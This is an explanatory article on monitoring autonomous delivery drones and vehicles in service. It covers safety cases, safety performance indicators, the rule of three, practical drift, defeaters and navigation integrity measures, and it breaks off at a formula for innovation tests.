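# Monitoring autonomous aircraft and vehicles in service: indicators, weak signals, alert load and operator response

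## Why a completed mission is weak evidence of safety

In-service monitoring means collecting data from a machine's ordinary work to check that it is still as safe as people judged it to be when they approved it. Autonomous drones and road vehicles need it more than most machines because their software changes often and they meet conditions that no test programme covered.

Delivery drones fly beyond their pilots' sight on routes planned by software. At the drone delivery company Wing, pilots in remote operations centres oversee many flights across a service area, while the aircraft monitor their own condition and respond to most problems themselves. The United States has no general rule for such flights yet. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline. Meanwhile,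 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, grants waivers company by company. Its *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Manna Drone Delivery lets one remote pilot control up to ten aircraft. Its *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing allowed up to fifty, but only in areas closed to everyone outside the operation.

The running example is an invented company that makes 5,000 delivery flights a month, with each operator supervising up to ten drones. It is small by current standards. According to DroneXL (2026), Walmart made more than 400,000 drone deliveries in the 89 days to 30 April, or about 4,500 a day. Even if every flight in the company's first month ends with the parcel delivered and the drone back at base, that is weak evidence that the operation is safe. A rare accident may not have had time to happen, and the margins that keep it rare may be shrinking.

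### Safety cases, hazards and barriers

Before an aircraft flies, the company writes a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Koopman (2024) adds that the argument must be compelling, comprehensible and sound. The argument consists of claims, which are statements that can be true or false. In an example from Koopman (2021), the top claim is that a vehicle avoids pedestrians. Three narrower claims support it: the vehicle detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it detects, and stops if it cannot manoeuvre. Each of these needs its own evidence from tests, analysis or simulation.

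The drone company's safety case might claim that lost links are rare enough, where a lost link is a loss of the command connection for longer than a set time. A radio survey of the routes supports that claim on the day of the survey, but a new building can make it false a year later even if the drones haven't changed. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation* (RAS stands for robotics and autonomous systems) therefore starts from the assumptions in the safety case. Someone has to monitor any assumption that the system's safety depends on and that could fail in operation. The guidance gives the example of a camera that needs a minimum level of light.

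A hazard is a condition with the potential to cause harm, and people often confuse it with the harm itself. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) *Safety Management Manual* (2018) gives the example of a fifteen-knot wind, which helps an aircraft take off and land when it blows straight down the runway. The same wind may be a hazard when it blows across the runway, and a possible consequence is that the aircraft slides off the side.

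A barrier is a function that stops a hazard from arising or keeps it from becoming an accident. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows barriers in a "bow tie" diagram, which has the hazard in the centre, its causes and the prevention barriers on the left, and its consequences and the recovery barriers on the right. For a drone, a second radio channel would help prevent a lost link. If the link fails anyway, a pre-programmed route can bring the aircraft home, and a parachute can soften a fall. The FAA requires Manna to have both the route and the parachute, along with an independent system for ending the flight safely if command and control fail.

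This layering makes a completed mission hard to interpret. ICAO's manual uses James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of defence has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up, which they usually do not. A flight is recorded as a completed mission even if the radio failed and the pre-programmed route saved the drone, or if the parachute would not have opened had it been needed. Reason calls a fault like the one in the parachute a latent condition, and it can lie dormant for years.

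### Lagging and leading indicators

Lagging indicators measure outcomes that have already occurred, mainly accidents. Aviation has long favoured them because accidents are easy to notice and count. The *Safety Management Manual* notes that an organisation may have one accident in a year or none, which is too few to reveal a trend, and that having none can create false confidence in an operation that is close to disaster.

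A leading indicator measures something that comes earlier, often a precursor, which is an event or condition on a known path to an accident. Usage varies. ICAO classes precursors as lagging indicators, as frequent events of low severity, and keeps "leading" for the work that an organisation does to stay safe. In its example of birds near an airport, bird strikes are the lagging indicator, radar detections of birds are the precursor, and bird-scaring patrols are the leading indicator. Under either label, precursors are useful to a drone operator because they occur before an accident and far more often. If the link drops on one flight in a thousand, the example company sees about five lost links a month, and a tripling to fifteen would show within weeks.

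Using a count of lost links to judge safety assumes that lost links can lead to harm. A company can also lower the count without making anyone safer, for instance by lengthening the time after which an interruption qualifies. Accident counts do not have this weakness, which is one reason to keep both. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, a report on how Britain might regulate automated road vehicles, recommends a combination of measures because no single measure from traffic safety statistics is sufficient.

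### Checks in flight and analysis across flights

Some monitoring happens during flight to trigger an immediate response. Manna's waiver requires the pilot's ground station to show each drone's position, altitude, battery condition, signal strength and navigation signal in real time, and to alert the pilot to degraded performance, a lost link, an intrusion or a drone leaving its permitted area. Some responses are automatic, such as holding position or returning home. This monitoring concerns only the current flight and its next few seconds or minutes.

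Other monitoring is done after flights, across hundreds or thousands of them, and tests the safety case. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) call in-flight monitoring the inner loop and monitoring between missions the outer loop. The outer loop is the main subject from here on. Its basic tool is the safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case.

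The outer loop uses the records of the inner one. Suppose a drone loses its link over a park, holds for eight seconds, reconnects and delivers the parcel. The in-flight check worked, so the operator on shift has nothing more to do, but the analyst still adds the lost link to a count. If that count has tripled since spring, the claim that lost links are rare enough may no longer be true, which no single flight could have shown. A company that discards its alert logs once the drones return loses most of its ability to detect such a change.

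### Practical drift

The margins in a safety case are seldom lost through a single decision. Scott Snook's theory of practical drift, which ICAO adopts in its manual, describes how real operation gradually departs from the design. Designers assume that the technology will perform as predicted and that people will follow the procedures. In daily work, some procedures turn out not to fit, and staff find workarounds that keep the service running but may also bypass a barrier. Snook holds that some drift is inevitable in any system, however carefully it is designed.

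Denney and Pai work through a constructed case of an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline, and a controller steers. The barriers against running off the side of the runway include switching away from the neural network when its estimates go wrong, and emergency braking if the aircraft strays too far.

The airport wants each aircraft to spend less time on the runway. The limits look generous on a wide, dry runway in clear weather, so the operator lets the aircraft stray further before the neural network is switched out. Traffic moves faster and no aircraft leaves the runway. Later the operator also widens the permitted distance from the centreline, and the brakes come on later than the safety case specified, again without incident. The aircraft now regularly enters states that the safety case ruled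 out, but nobody sees these as violations because punctuality has improved and no harm has occurred. The risk has risen nonetheless. Denney and Pai compare this to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier.

Nobody in this story is reckless. Each change is an ordinary trade between safety and performance, and each week without an incident makes the previous change seem justified. A delivery company might be tempted in similar ways to accept a slightly weaker signal on a popular route, or to have every operator supervise the full ten drones all evening when the safety case assumed that workload only for brief peaks.

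Denney and Pai use the term only for changes inside the system and treat changes outside it, such as worse weather or busier airspace, as drift of the operating environment. The remedies differ because an operator can reverse its own decisions but cannot control the weather. Either kind of change can make a claim false even while every mission succeeds.

### What zero accidents can show

A record without accidents does carry some information about the accident rate. If each flight independently has the same probability *p* of an accident, the chance that *n* flights all pass without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At any higher rate, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the accident rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.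 *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder addressed to surgeons, credits it to Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

After one clean month, or 5,000 flights, the example company's bound is 6 in 10,000. After a clean year, or 60,000 flights, it is 1 in 20,000. At that rate, the company would still average three accidents a year. The bound is always the rate that would produce an average of three accidents in the period just observed.

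To lower the bound to one accident per million flights, the company would need to complete three million flights without an accident, which would take it fifty years. Wing has completed more than a million commercial deliveries worldwide, according to DroneXL, but even a million flights without an accident would leave the bound at three per million.

Accident-free years are just as poor at revealing drift. Suppose the true accident rate starts at one in a million and practical drift multiplies it by ten. The chance of an accident-free year then falls from about 94% to about 55%, so the company would still probably finish the year with nothing in its accident record to show the increased risk.

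The bound can also make people overestimate the risk, because it is the upper limit consistent with the data and the true rate may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a bound chosen out of caution may backfire when people use it in further predictions and decisions. Suppose the company opens a second route and flies it 500 times without an accident. The bound for that route is 6 in 1,000, or 120 times the bound for the 60,000 earlier flights. A manager who mistook the two bounds for estimates would think the new route far more dangerous, when the only known difference is that it has had fewer flights. Winkler and colleagues recommend that analysts use everything they know to make a candid estimate rather than a conservative one.

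### Independent flights and an unchanged system

The rule of three needs independent events and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. Drone flights satisfy neither condition fully.

Ten drones under one operator share that operator's attention and usually the same weather, radio network and software, so one fault can affect all of them. The FAA requires that a failure in one of Manna's aircraft not interfere with the others, but drones flying together would still share the same weather. In the extreme case, where ten drones always fly together and either all crash or all come home, 60,000 flights count as only 6,000 independent trials, and the bound after a clean year rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000. Real fleets fall between this case and full independence. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle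 Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe the same problem in an automated vehicle's successive decisions and conclude that independence holds only approximately at best.

The assumption of constant probability is weaker still, because of software updates. An update can change how a drone estimates its position or when it decides to turn back, so earlier flights are then evidence about a different system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. For machine-learning components, it considers reuse of older data probably infeasible, since nobody can explain well enough what the new version does differently. On that view, the flight count restarts at zero with each release. If the example company updates its drones monthly, its bound never falls below 6 in 10,000,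 however many years it flies. Manna's waiver treats a software upgrade as maintenance and requires a test flight afterwards, which is a sensible way to catch a gross fault but adds only one flight to the new count.

After a small correction to an aircraft, an operator has to decide how much of the past year's flying still counts as evidence of safety. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the habit of either discarding all earlier evidence or keeping all of it, and look for a middle course. Their example is an automated car with a good winter record that now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They compute the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs and the driving record. In their numerical example,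 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones, and even that depends on the judgement that summer is no worse. They held the car itself fixed and left software updates to future work, so an operator cannot simply apply the same reduction after a release.

More detailed records can help, but someone has to decide to keep them. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that can fail either by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log records a failure but not its type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously. A list of completed deliveries is even less detailed, since it has the same entry for a flight that went to plan as for one that lost its link twice and landed with its battery nearly empty.

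## Deriving the indicators from the safety case

A drone can record hundreds of quantities on every flight, and a company has to decide which of them bear on safety. The safety case is a better place to start than the aircraft's existing logs, which engineers usually set up for maintenance or debugging and which may leave out measurements that matter for the safety of people on the ground. An analyst can take each claim in the safety case, ask what might happen in service to make it false, and choose a measurement that would reveal it.

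### What counts as a safety performance indicator

Aviation has long used the term "safety performance indicator" for measures of day-to-day operation. The stricter meaning, in which every indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case, comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists both lightweight drones and self-driving cars within the standard's scope. The standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, but it sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means. An indicator can therefore show only whether a company is meeting the claims in its own safety case, and a reviewer still has to judge whether those claims are demanding enough. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking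 Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), conformance to the standard involves both self-assessment and independent assessment.

ANSI/UL 4600's general description of a safety performance indicator (SPI) was too loose because it covered any performance metric related to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) therefore requires both a threshold and a link to a claim in the safety case. The value must be measured rather than derived from theory. Comparing it with the threshold gives a result of true or false, and a false result is a violation that counts against the claim.

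A number fails this test if it lacks a threshold or a claim. If a camera misses 1% of the objects in front of it, whether that is good enough depends on how many of the missed objects the other sensors catch. Koopman and Kane class a number without a claim as a key performance indicator, a general measure of how well a product works, such as how smoothly a car takes corners. Passengers care about smooth cornering, but clumsy steering may or may not go along with more crashes.

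Delivery time is the equivalent for a drone company. Customers notice it and managers track it, but a slow delivery is not in itself dangerous. The same data could still become a safety performance indicator. Suppose the safety case claims that drones land with enough battery in reserve, and the engineers calculated that reserve for flights of up to twenty minutes. The share of flights longer than twenty minutes then bears directly on the claim.

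A violation may also be undetectable from a single aircraft's data. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. When a vehicle has such an incident, it may be the one the safety case allowed or one of too many. Telling which requires comparing the whole fleet's incident history with its exposure, the amount of operation over which events are counted.

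### From a claim to a trigger

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems through the Analysis of Safety* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) sets out a procedure for working out what would make a claim false. Before deployment, the analyst writes a challenge claim for each claim, assumption and item of evidence in the safety case. A challenge claim is a statement that, if it became true in operation, would defeat the item it challenges. The analyst next names the counter-evidence that would show the challenge to be true, then defines a monitor (what to observe), a criterion (how to judge the observation) and a trigger (the result that confirms the counter-evidence).

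The worked example is an automated road vehicle with a component that detects objects. The safety case includes the claim that this component meets a safety requirement. Test results support the claim, provided that the test cases covered the conditions on the road and the test platform resembled the real vehicle. Another branch of the argument covers how engineers designed and built the component.

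Each part of this argument can fail in a different way. The component may perform worse on the road than the requirement allows, which detection records can show. The surroundings may differ from those the developers predicted, which can show up in measurements of light and colour in the camera images. A garage may have fitted a new sensor, so that the tests no longer describe the vehicle, or an update may have replaced the software whose development the safety case describes. Reports of changes to the vehicle can reveal the new sensor, and software version numbers can reveal the update.

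For detection performance, the monitor is the number of pedestrians the component misses across the whole fleet. The criterion is misses per 1,000 miles, and the trigger is a rate more than 10% above the rate in testing. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy chose that margin because the component had comfortably beaten the requirement in testing, so a small decline would not yet be dangerous. Suppose the tests found 2 misses per 1,000 miles and the requirement allowed 3. The trigger would then be any rate above 2.2, which gives the company time to investigate before the vehicles break the requirement. Counting across the fleet matters because one car would drive too few miles to distinguish a rate of 2.2 from a rate of 2.

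Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, suggests a way to count some of the pedestrians that sensors miss, for vehicles that combine three types of sensor by majority vote. When two sensors report an object and the third does not, the vehicle still behaves safely, and the log can record a probable miss by the third. A pedestrian whom all three sensors miss leaves no such trace, so the count is a lower limit.

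Several of the other monitors need no sensor. One triggers when a camera has gone more than six months without calibration, and another when a vehicle is running an unapproved software version. The monitors also include incident reports from the people who operate the vehicles. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count such office procedures as run-time monitors, which is useful for a small company because checking version numbers costs almost nothing.

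The example is simplified and constructed, and trials by independent engineers and observation of real operations were left to future work. It therefore provides no evidence that monitors chosen this way catch more problems than those an experienced engineer would pick unaided. Choosing monitors this way does let an outsider trace every monitor to the claim it serves and see which claims have no monitor.

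### Indicators for the delivery company

The drone company can apply the same steps to its claim that lost links are rare enough. The challenge is that the radio survey no longer describes the routes. The counter-evidence would be a higher rate of lost links than the company expected from the survey. The monitor records every lost link, the criterion is the number per 1,000 flights on each route, and the trigger is a rate above the one in the safety case.

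The words "on each route" come from thinking about the challenge. Suppose the company flies ten equally busy routes and expects five lost links a month in total, or one every two months on each route. If a building triples the rate on one route, the expected monthly total rises only from five to six, which looks like chance. An analyst who had started from the existing monthly total might never have split it by route.

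The safety case also relies on barriers, which can hide the failures they absorb. Koopman describes a vehicle with two computers, each able to take over from the other. If one crashes every ten minutes, a passenger could ride all day without noticing. But if the designers assumed one crash a year, both computers will fail together far sooner than the designers calculated. If crashes are independent and restarts are quick, the rate of double failures grows with the square of the crash rate, so computers that crash ten times as often as planned fail together about a hundred times as often.

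For this reason, a fallback needs two measurements: how often the system invokes it and how often it works. Koopman gives the case of a fallback that designers expect to work 99% of the time but that works only 90% of the time. With 60 lost links a year, the delivery company's automatic return would fail on average about once every twenty months at the first rate and six times a year at the second. The link indicator would not show this difference, because the number of lost links would be the same in both cases.

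The table below extends the method to eight parts of the company's safety case. "Detect and avoid" is the function that finds other aircraft and keeps a safe distance from them. A nuisance alert is one that works as designed but requires no action.

| Area | Claim | Challenge from operation | Monitor and criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Drones know their position well enough to stay in their corridors | Satellite signals reflect off new buildings | Position errors per 1,000 flights on each route | Large errors are more frequent than the safety case assumes |
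| Link | Lost links are rare enough | A new building blocks the signal | Lost links per 1,000 flights on each route | The rate exceeds the assumed rate |
| Separation | Detect and avoid keeps drones a safe distance from other aircraft | The sensors find some types of aircraft too late | Closest distance in each encounter | Close encounters are more frequent than assumed |
| Fallback | The automatic return brings a drone home after a lost link | The stored route is out of date or the battery is too low | Share of automatic returns that end safely | The share falls below the assumed success rate |
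| Alerts | Operators can attend to every alert that needs action | Nuisance alerts crowd out the others | Alerts per operator per hour, and the share that need action | The load exceeds the assumed maximum |
| Operator response | Operators act in time while supervising ten drones | Several drones need help at once | Time from alert to correct action, by number of drones | Late responses are more frequent than assumed |
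| Operating conditions | Flights stay within the conditions that the evidence covers | Weather or air traffic changes | Wind, visibility and traffic on each flight | A flight takes place outside those conditions |
| Software changes | Each drone flies the version that the evidence describes | A drone receives an unapproved release | Software version at each take-off | The version is not on the approved list |

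Unlike the other rows, the last two need only a single event to trigger them. They protect the evidence behind all the other claims. Any update may invalidate earlier experience, as Koopman notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), so the approval itself should include checking which claims the new version affects. UL 4600 also requires companies to link indicator data to the configuration that produced it and to consider whether an update calls for new indicators. Without a version number stored with each lost link, the company could not tell later whether the trouble began with a release or with a building.

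Maintaining these connections by hand is tedious once a safety case has hundreds of claims. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose attaching machine-readable tags to the claims. The tags record the monitor for a claim, the lowest acceptable confidence, and the estimated effort of producing fresh evidence. When a monitor detects a violation, software would mark the claim as reopened, and engineers would use the tags to decide what to check again after a change. They have built only the part that works before deployment, and demonstrated it on a scenario in which a robot inspects a nuclear store.

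### Defeaters and the choice of claims

Few companies could attach an indicator to every claim in a full safety case, so they need to set priorities. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, focus on the claims experts know least about. They identify these using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that keeps ignorance separate from disbelief. Ordinary probability divides all belief between "true" and "false", so an assessor who has studied a claim and found the evidence evenly balanced gives the same answer, 50%, as one who knows nothing about it. Dempster-Shafer theory adds a third share for "don't know", and the three add up to one.

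An expert scores each of the lowest-level claims twice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The decision score *D* runs from outright rejection to full acceptance, and the confidence score *C* reflects how much information the expert has. Three formulas convert the scores:

- belief = *D* − (1 − *C*)/2
- disbelief = (1 + *C*)/2 − *D*
- uncertainty = 1 − *C*

The example is a function that steers a car through roadworks. One claim is that the car detects an object early enough to avoid hitting it. The expert was undecided about this claim (*D* = 0.5) and moderately well informed (*C* = 0.6), which gives a belief of 0.3, a disbelief of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.4.

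Where a claim needs all of its sub-claims to be true, Laxman and colleagues multiply the beliefs together. In their example, the five lowest-level claims have beliefs between 0.2 and 0.8, and the top claim, that the car passes through roadworks safely, has a belief of less than 0.02. This low figure is not alarming by itself, because multiplication reduces belief in any long argument. Ten sub-claims with a belief of 0.9 each would leave only 0.35 at the top. To choose indicators, Laxman and colleagues set a limit of 0.2 on uncertainty and look more closely at the three lowest-level claims that exceed it, so the choice does not depend on the top figure.

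They examine those claims by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, as when a new building blocks a link that was claimed to be reliable. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance if the surveyors' radio was out of calibration. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step from evidence to conclusion, as when surveyors measure the signal accurately at street level but the drones fly at sixty metres. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's challenge claims serve much the same purpose, but the three types help an analyst notice that a claim can lose its support even when nothing contradicts it directly.

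Engineers can answer some defeaters with a better argument or a new test. For those that only field data can resolve, Laxman and colleagues define indicators. The one for the doubt about early detection tracks how often the car first detects an object too late to avoid it. Two others track how often the steering and speed controller reaches the upper or lower limit of its output. Laxman and colleagues have not yet set values for the thresholds or collected field data.

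This method places indicators only where experts admit to being unsure, but practical drift often undermines assumptions that everybody was sure about. If the radio survey was thorough, an expert might accept the link claim with a confidence of 0.9, and its uncertainty of 0.1 would fall below the limit. The claim would then get no indicator, and nobody would notice if the survey went out of date. A company would do better to challenge every claim, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do, and to use the uncertainty scores and the severity of the consequences to decide which indicators to build first.

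Whichever method it uses, the company will need to know years later why it took a particular doubt seriously or dismissed it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard form for recording this, based on a review of 46 publications. Each card records which claim the defeater affects, why it matters, who raised it, when it arises, where in the system it applies, and how the company is monitoring or mitigating it. The card also lists any remaining risk and the events that should prompt a review of the defeater. Several published defeaters amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work", and the form is meant to prevent such vague entries.

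One of their cards concerns a drone's detect-and-avoid function, which combines radar, cameras and the position broadcasts of other aircraft. The safety argument was based on the assumption that using several sensors makes detection more reliable. In glare or partial cloud, however, the sensors can disagree, and the function alternates between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card is more useful as an example of the format than as evidence about drones, because it inconsistently presents delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violations of a two-second limit. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its cards with minor, easily answered doubts and leaves out the serious ones. The card format makes this easier for reviewers to spot but cannot prevent it.

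### Testing the set of indicators

A company that has chosen its indicators relies on a further argument, usually unstated, that they will keep the safety case valid. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument. Its top claim is that the company uses its indicators to keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. This holds only if the company defines the indicators systematically, collects and analyses violations in time, and responds adequately. The first condition requires enough lagging indicators to register every loss, incident and near miss at the level of the whole vehicle. A near miss is an event that came close to an accident by a stated measure but caused no harm. Because UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, the condition also requires leading indicators that warn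 staff early enough to act.

Because the argument was written out, Ratiu and colleagues could challenge it with eleven claims, for example that no set of indicators may be sufficient for so complex a system, or that a warning may come too late to prevent a loss. They then propose eight "meta-indicators", which monitor how well the other indicators are working. One records any loss that occurs without a violation lower down in the safety case, since the lower indicators should have given warning. Another records a second violation of the same indicator before staff have finished analysing the first, which suggests that the safety team cannot keep up. A third records violations that continue after the company has supposedly fixed the cause. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tried the meta-indicators on a real fleet, but the delivery company could compile these three from records that a competent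 safety office already keeps.

An indicator can stay within its threshold while its claim is false. Ratiu and colleagues treat this as part of the definition, because an indicator captures only some of the ways a claim can fail. The delivery company might record few lost links and still have an unsafe link if commands regularly arrive two seconds late. The count may also be low because a logging fault has stopped it, or because a new route has had too few flights for the count to be informative.

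*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a way to feed indicator results back into the safety case. Confidence in a claim rises gradually while its indicator stays within the threshold and falls at once after a violation. In the demonstration, a simulated car has to detect traffic cones, and the indicator is the share of nearby cones it misses. The asymmetry is sensible for a safety measure, but a long run without violations should raise confidence only to the extent that the indicator represents the claim. For example, a thousand hours without a violation on a count of lost links should not raise confidence that commands arrive promptly, because a working link can still deliver commands late.

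There is less agreement on what a violation means. Koopman and Kane hold that it falsifies the claim. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow the company to offer a rebuttal, for example that other sensors are still finding the pedestrians that one component misses, or that the trigger was wrong. The two positions are closer than they look. A miss rate 10% above the test result falsifies the claim that the component performs on the road as it did in testing, but the component may still meet its safety requirement. A company can avoid this confusion by wording each claim to match its threshold. It should also put any rebuttal in writing, because an unrecorded habit of explaining violations away is a form of practical drift.

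### Hazards missing from the safety case

A more serious gap in the method is that it can produce indicators only for claims that someone has written down. Koopman and Kane note that under UL 4600 anything related to safety belongs in the safety case, and whatever is not there is by definition unrelated to safety. This is a useful instruction for writers of safety cases, but it cannot be literally true, because a hazard that nobody thought of can still hurt people. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asks whether the usual definition of a safety case is broken, since it refers to "a given operating environment" while real environments change and nobody can define them completely.

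Part of Koopman's reply, in the 2020 work on metrics, is to count surprises. A surprise here is a gap in the requirements or in the designers' knowledge of the world, not an ordinary software bug. Possible signs include an object that the vehicle keeps reclassifying or can classify only with low confidence. Software engineers have long used the rate at which testing finds new bugs to estimate how many remain, and Koopman applies the same reasoning to surprises. If surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably occur about as often in early service. A rising rate may mean that the system has got worse or that the world has changed.

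The completeness of the safety case can be treated as a claim that unforeseen situations are acceptably rare, with a count of surprises as its indicator. The count can show that the safety case is missing something, but not what is missing. It also depends on staff looking for surprises, and a company whose staff dismiss odd events that did no harm will record very few. Someone also has to examine each possible surprise, because most will turn out to be ordinary faults.

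The delivery company therefore needs two sources of information that do not start from a claim. One is open-ended screening, a search of the flight data for anything unusual, whether or not an indicator covers it. The other is incident reports from operators, maintenance staff and the public. Suppose a drone snags a kite line over a park, jerks sideways, breaks free and delivers its parcel. The safety case does not cover kites, and the flight triggers none of the indicators in the table. Screening might pick out the sudden jump in motor current, or the operator might report that the aircraft lurched. If the analyst finds two more flights like it, the company can add a claim that its routes avoid places where people fly kites, and derive an indicator from what would make that claim false.

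## Measuring navigation accuracy and link quality

The delivery company's navigation and link indicators count large position errors and lost links. The company's flight records also show how close ordinary flights came to such events. If a corridor leaves 10 metres on either side of the planned path and a drone strays by 7 metres, 3 metres of margin remain. A company that tracks this margin can see it shrinking while every flight is still inside the limit.

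### Position error and path-following error

A drone can be off its planned path because its estimated position is wrong or because it has not flown where its navigation software steered it. Position-estimate error is the difference between the drone's true position and its estimated one. Path-following error is the difference between the estimated position and the planned path, and gusts often cause it. The total error is the sum of the two, taking direction into account. Suppose a drone is 5 metres to the right of its estimated position. If the estimate is 2 metres to the right of the path, the total error is 7 metres, but if the estimate is 2 metres to the left, the total is 3 metres.

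The autopilot steers by the aircraft's estimated position, so it can correct path-following error but not errors in the estimate itself. If the estimate is wrong by 8 metres, the logged positions may stay within a metre of the planned path while the aircraft flies along the edge of its corridor. A company that compares logged positions with planned routes is therefore checking how well the autopilot follows the path, and learns almost nothing about navigation accuracy.

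A drone cannot log the error in its position estimate because that would require knowing its true position. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, point out that a navigation system has to rely instead on indirect information about how large the error might be.

One such substitute is the uncertainty that the software calculates for each position. ADS-L, a proposed system for drones in Europe to broadcast their positions to other aircraft, sorts horizontal accuracy into classes such as better than 30, 10 or 3 metres, each at 95% confidence. One position in twenty may therefore be worse than its class suggests. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) notes that crewed aircraft keep about 5 nautical miles apart, while drone operations typically need only 50 to 200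 metres. An error of 30 metres is negligible at 5 nautical miles but is more than half of a 50-metre separation.

Satellite-signal quality is another substitute. Receivers can log the strength of each signal relative to noise, and the dilution of precision, which measures how much the satellites' arrangement in the sky magnifies errors. For ASSURE's *UAS Flight Data Research in Support of ASIAS* (2023), which the FAA sponsored, university researchers collected data from more than 1,000 drone flights and defined an event for low positional accuracy. For DJI drones, they used a "GPS health" score from 0 to 5. A drone scoring 2 or less has no satellite lock, and it needs at least 4 to set the home point it returns to when its battery is low. Such a score shows whether the receiver is working, but a receiver with a strong signal can still be metres out if the signal has bounced off a building.

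A company can also compare sensors with one another, for example by checking whether the movement seen by a camera matches that calculated from satellite signals. The best evidence comes from checking the drone's estimated position after the flight against an independent reference, such as surveyed landmarks in its photographs. This takes more work, so a small company might do it only on some routes or for a sample of flights.

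### Comparing a bound on error with the limit

Crewed aviation deals with the unknown position error by calculating a bound on it, called the protection level. The true error should exceed this distance only with a very small stated probability. The alert limit is the largest error the operation can tolerate. If the protection level rises above the alert limit, the aircraft must stop relying on that position, even though the actual error may be small.

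The alert limit applies only to error in the position estimate. If the company's corridor allows 10 metres of total error and its drones need 2 metres of that for path-following error, the alert limit is 8 metres. A protection level of 6 metres then leaves a margin of 2 metres. The smallest margin on each flight and the share of flight time without a valid protection level are both useful indicators.

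A dangerous failure occurs when the true error exceeds the alert limit, the software still reports the position as usable, and no effective warning arrives within a set time. Integrity risk is the probability of such a failure. Yan and colleagues stress that nobody can observe this risk directly. Engineers calculate it from assumptions about how large normal errors are, how often faults occur, and whether different errors tend to occur together. If an assumption is wrong, even an error-free calculation can be a poor guide to the risk in real operation.

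*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) tests protection levels, which are bounds on position error, on Hong Kong roads where tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals. In normal running, the system produced a valid protection level at 1,310 of 1,311 moments. When the experimenters injected faults, it did so at 1,296 of 1,311, and the true error stayed within every valid bound. By the rule of three, 1,296 successes show only that the bound fails less than about once in 430 times, and even that assumes independent moments, which successive moments on one journey are not. Requirements for aircraft approaches are nearer one in ten million, so field data cannot confirm that a bound meets them, although they can reveal a bound that fails too often.

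The Hong Kong system also produced a position at all 1,311 moments, including those without a valid bound, so a log of positions alone would have looked complete. The company should therefore record the protection level, and whether it was valid, with every position.

### Innovation tests

To combine its sensors, a drone usually runs a Kalman filter, a program that repeatedly predicts the next measurement, compares it with the one that arrives, and corrects the estimated position. The gap between the predicted and measured values is the innovation. A gap of 5 metres may be alarming or routine, depending on how precise the prediction and the measurement should have been. Engineers therefore scale it by its expected variance:

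normalised innovation squared = (measured − predicted)² / expected variance of the gap

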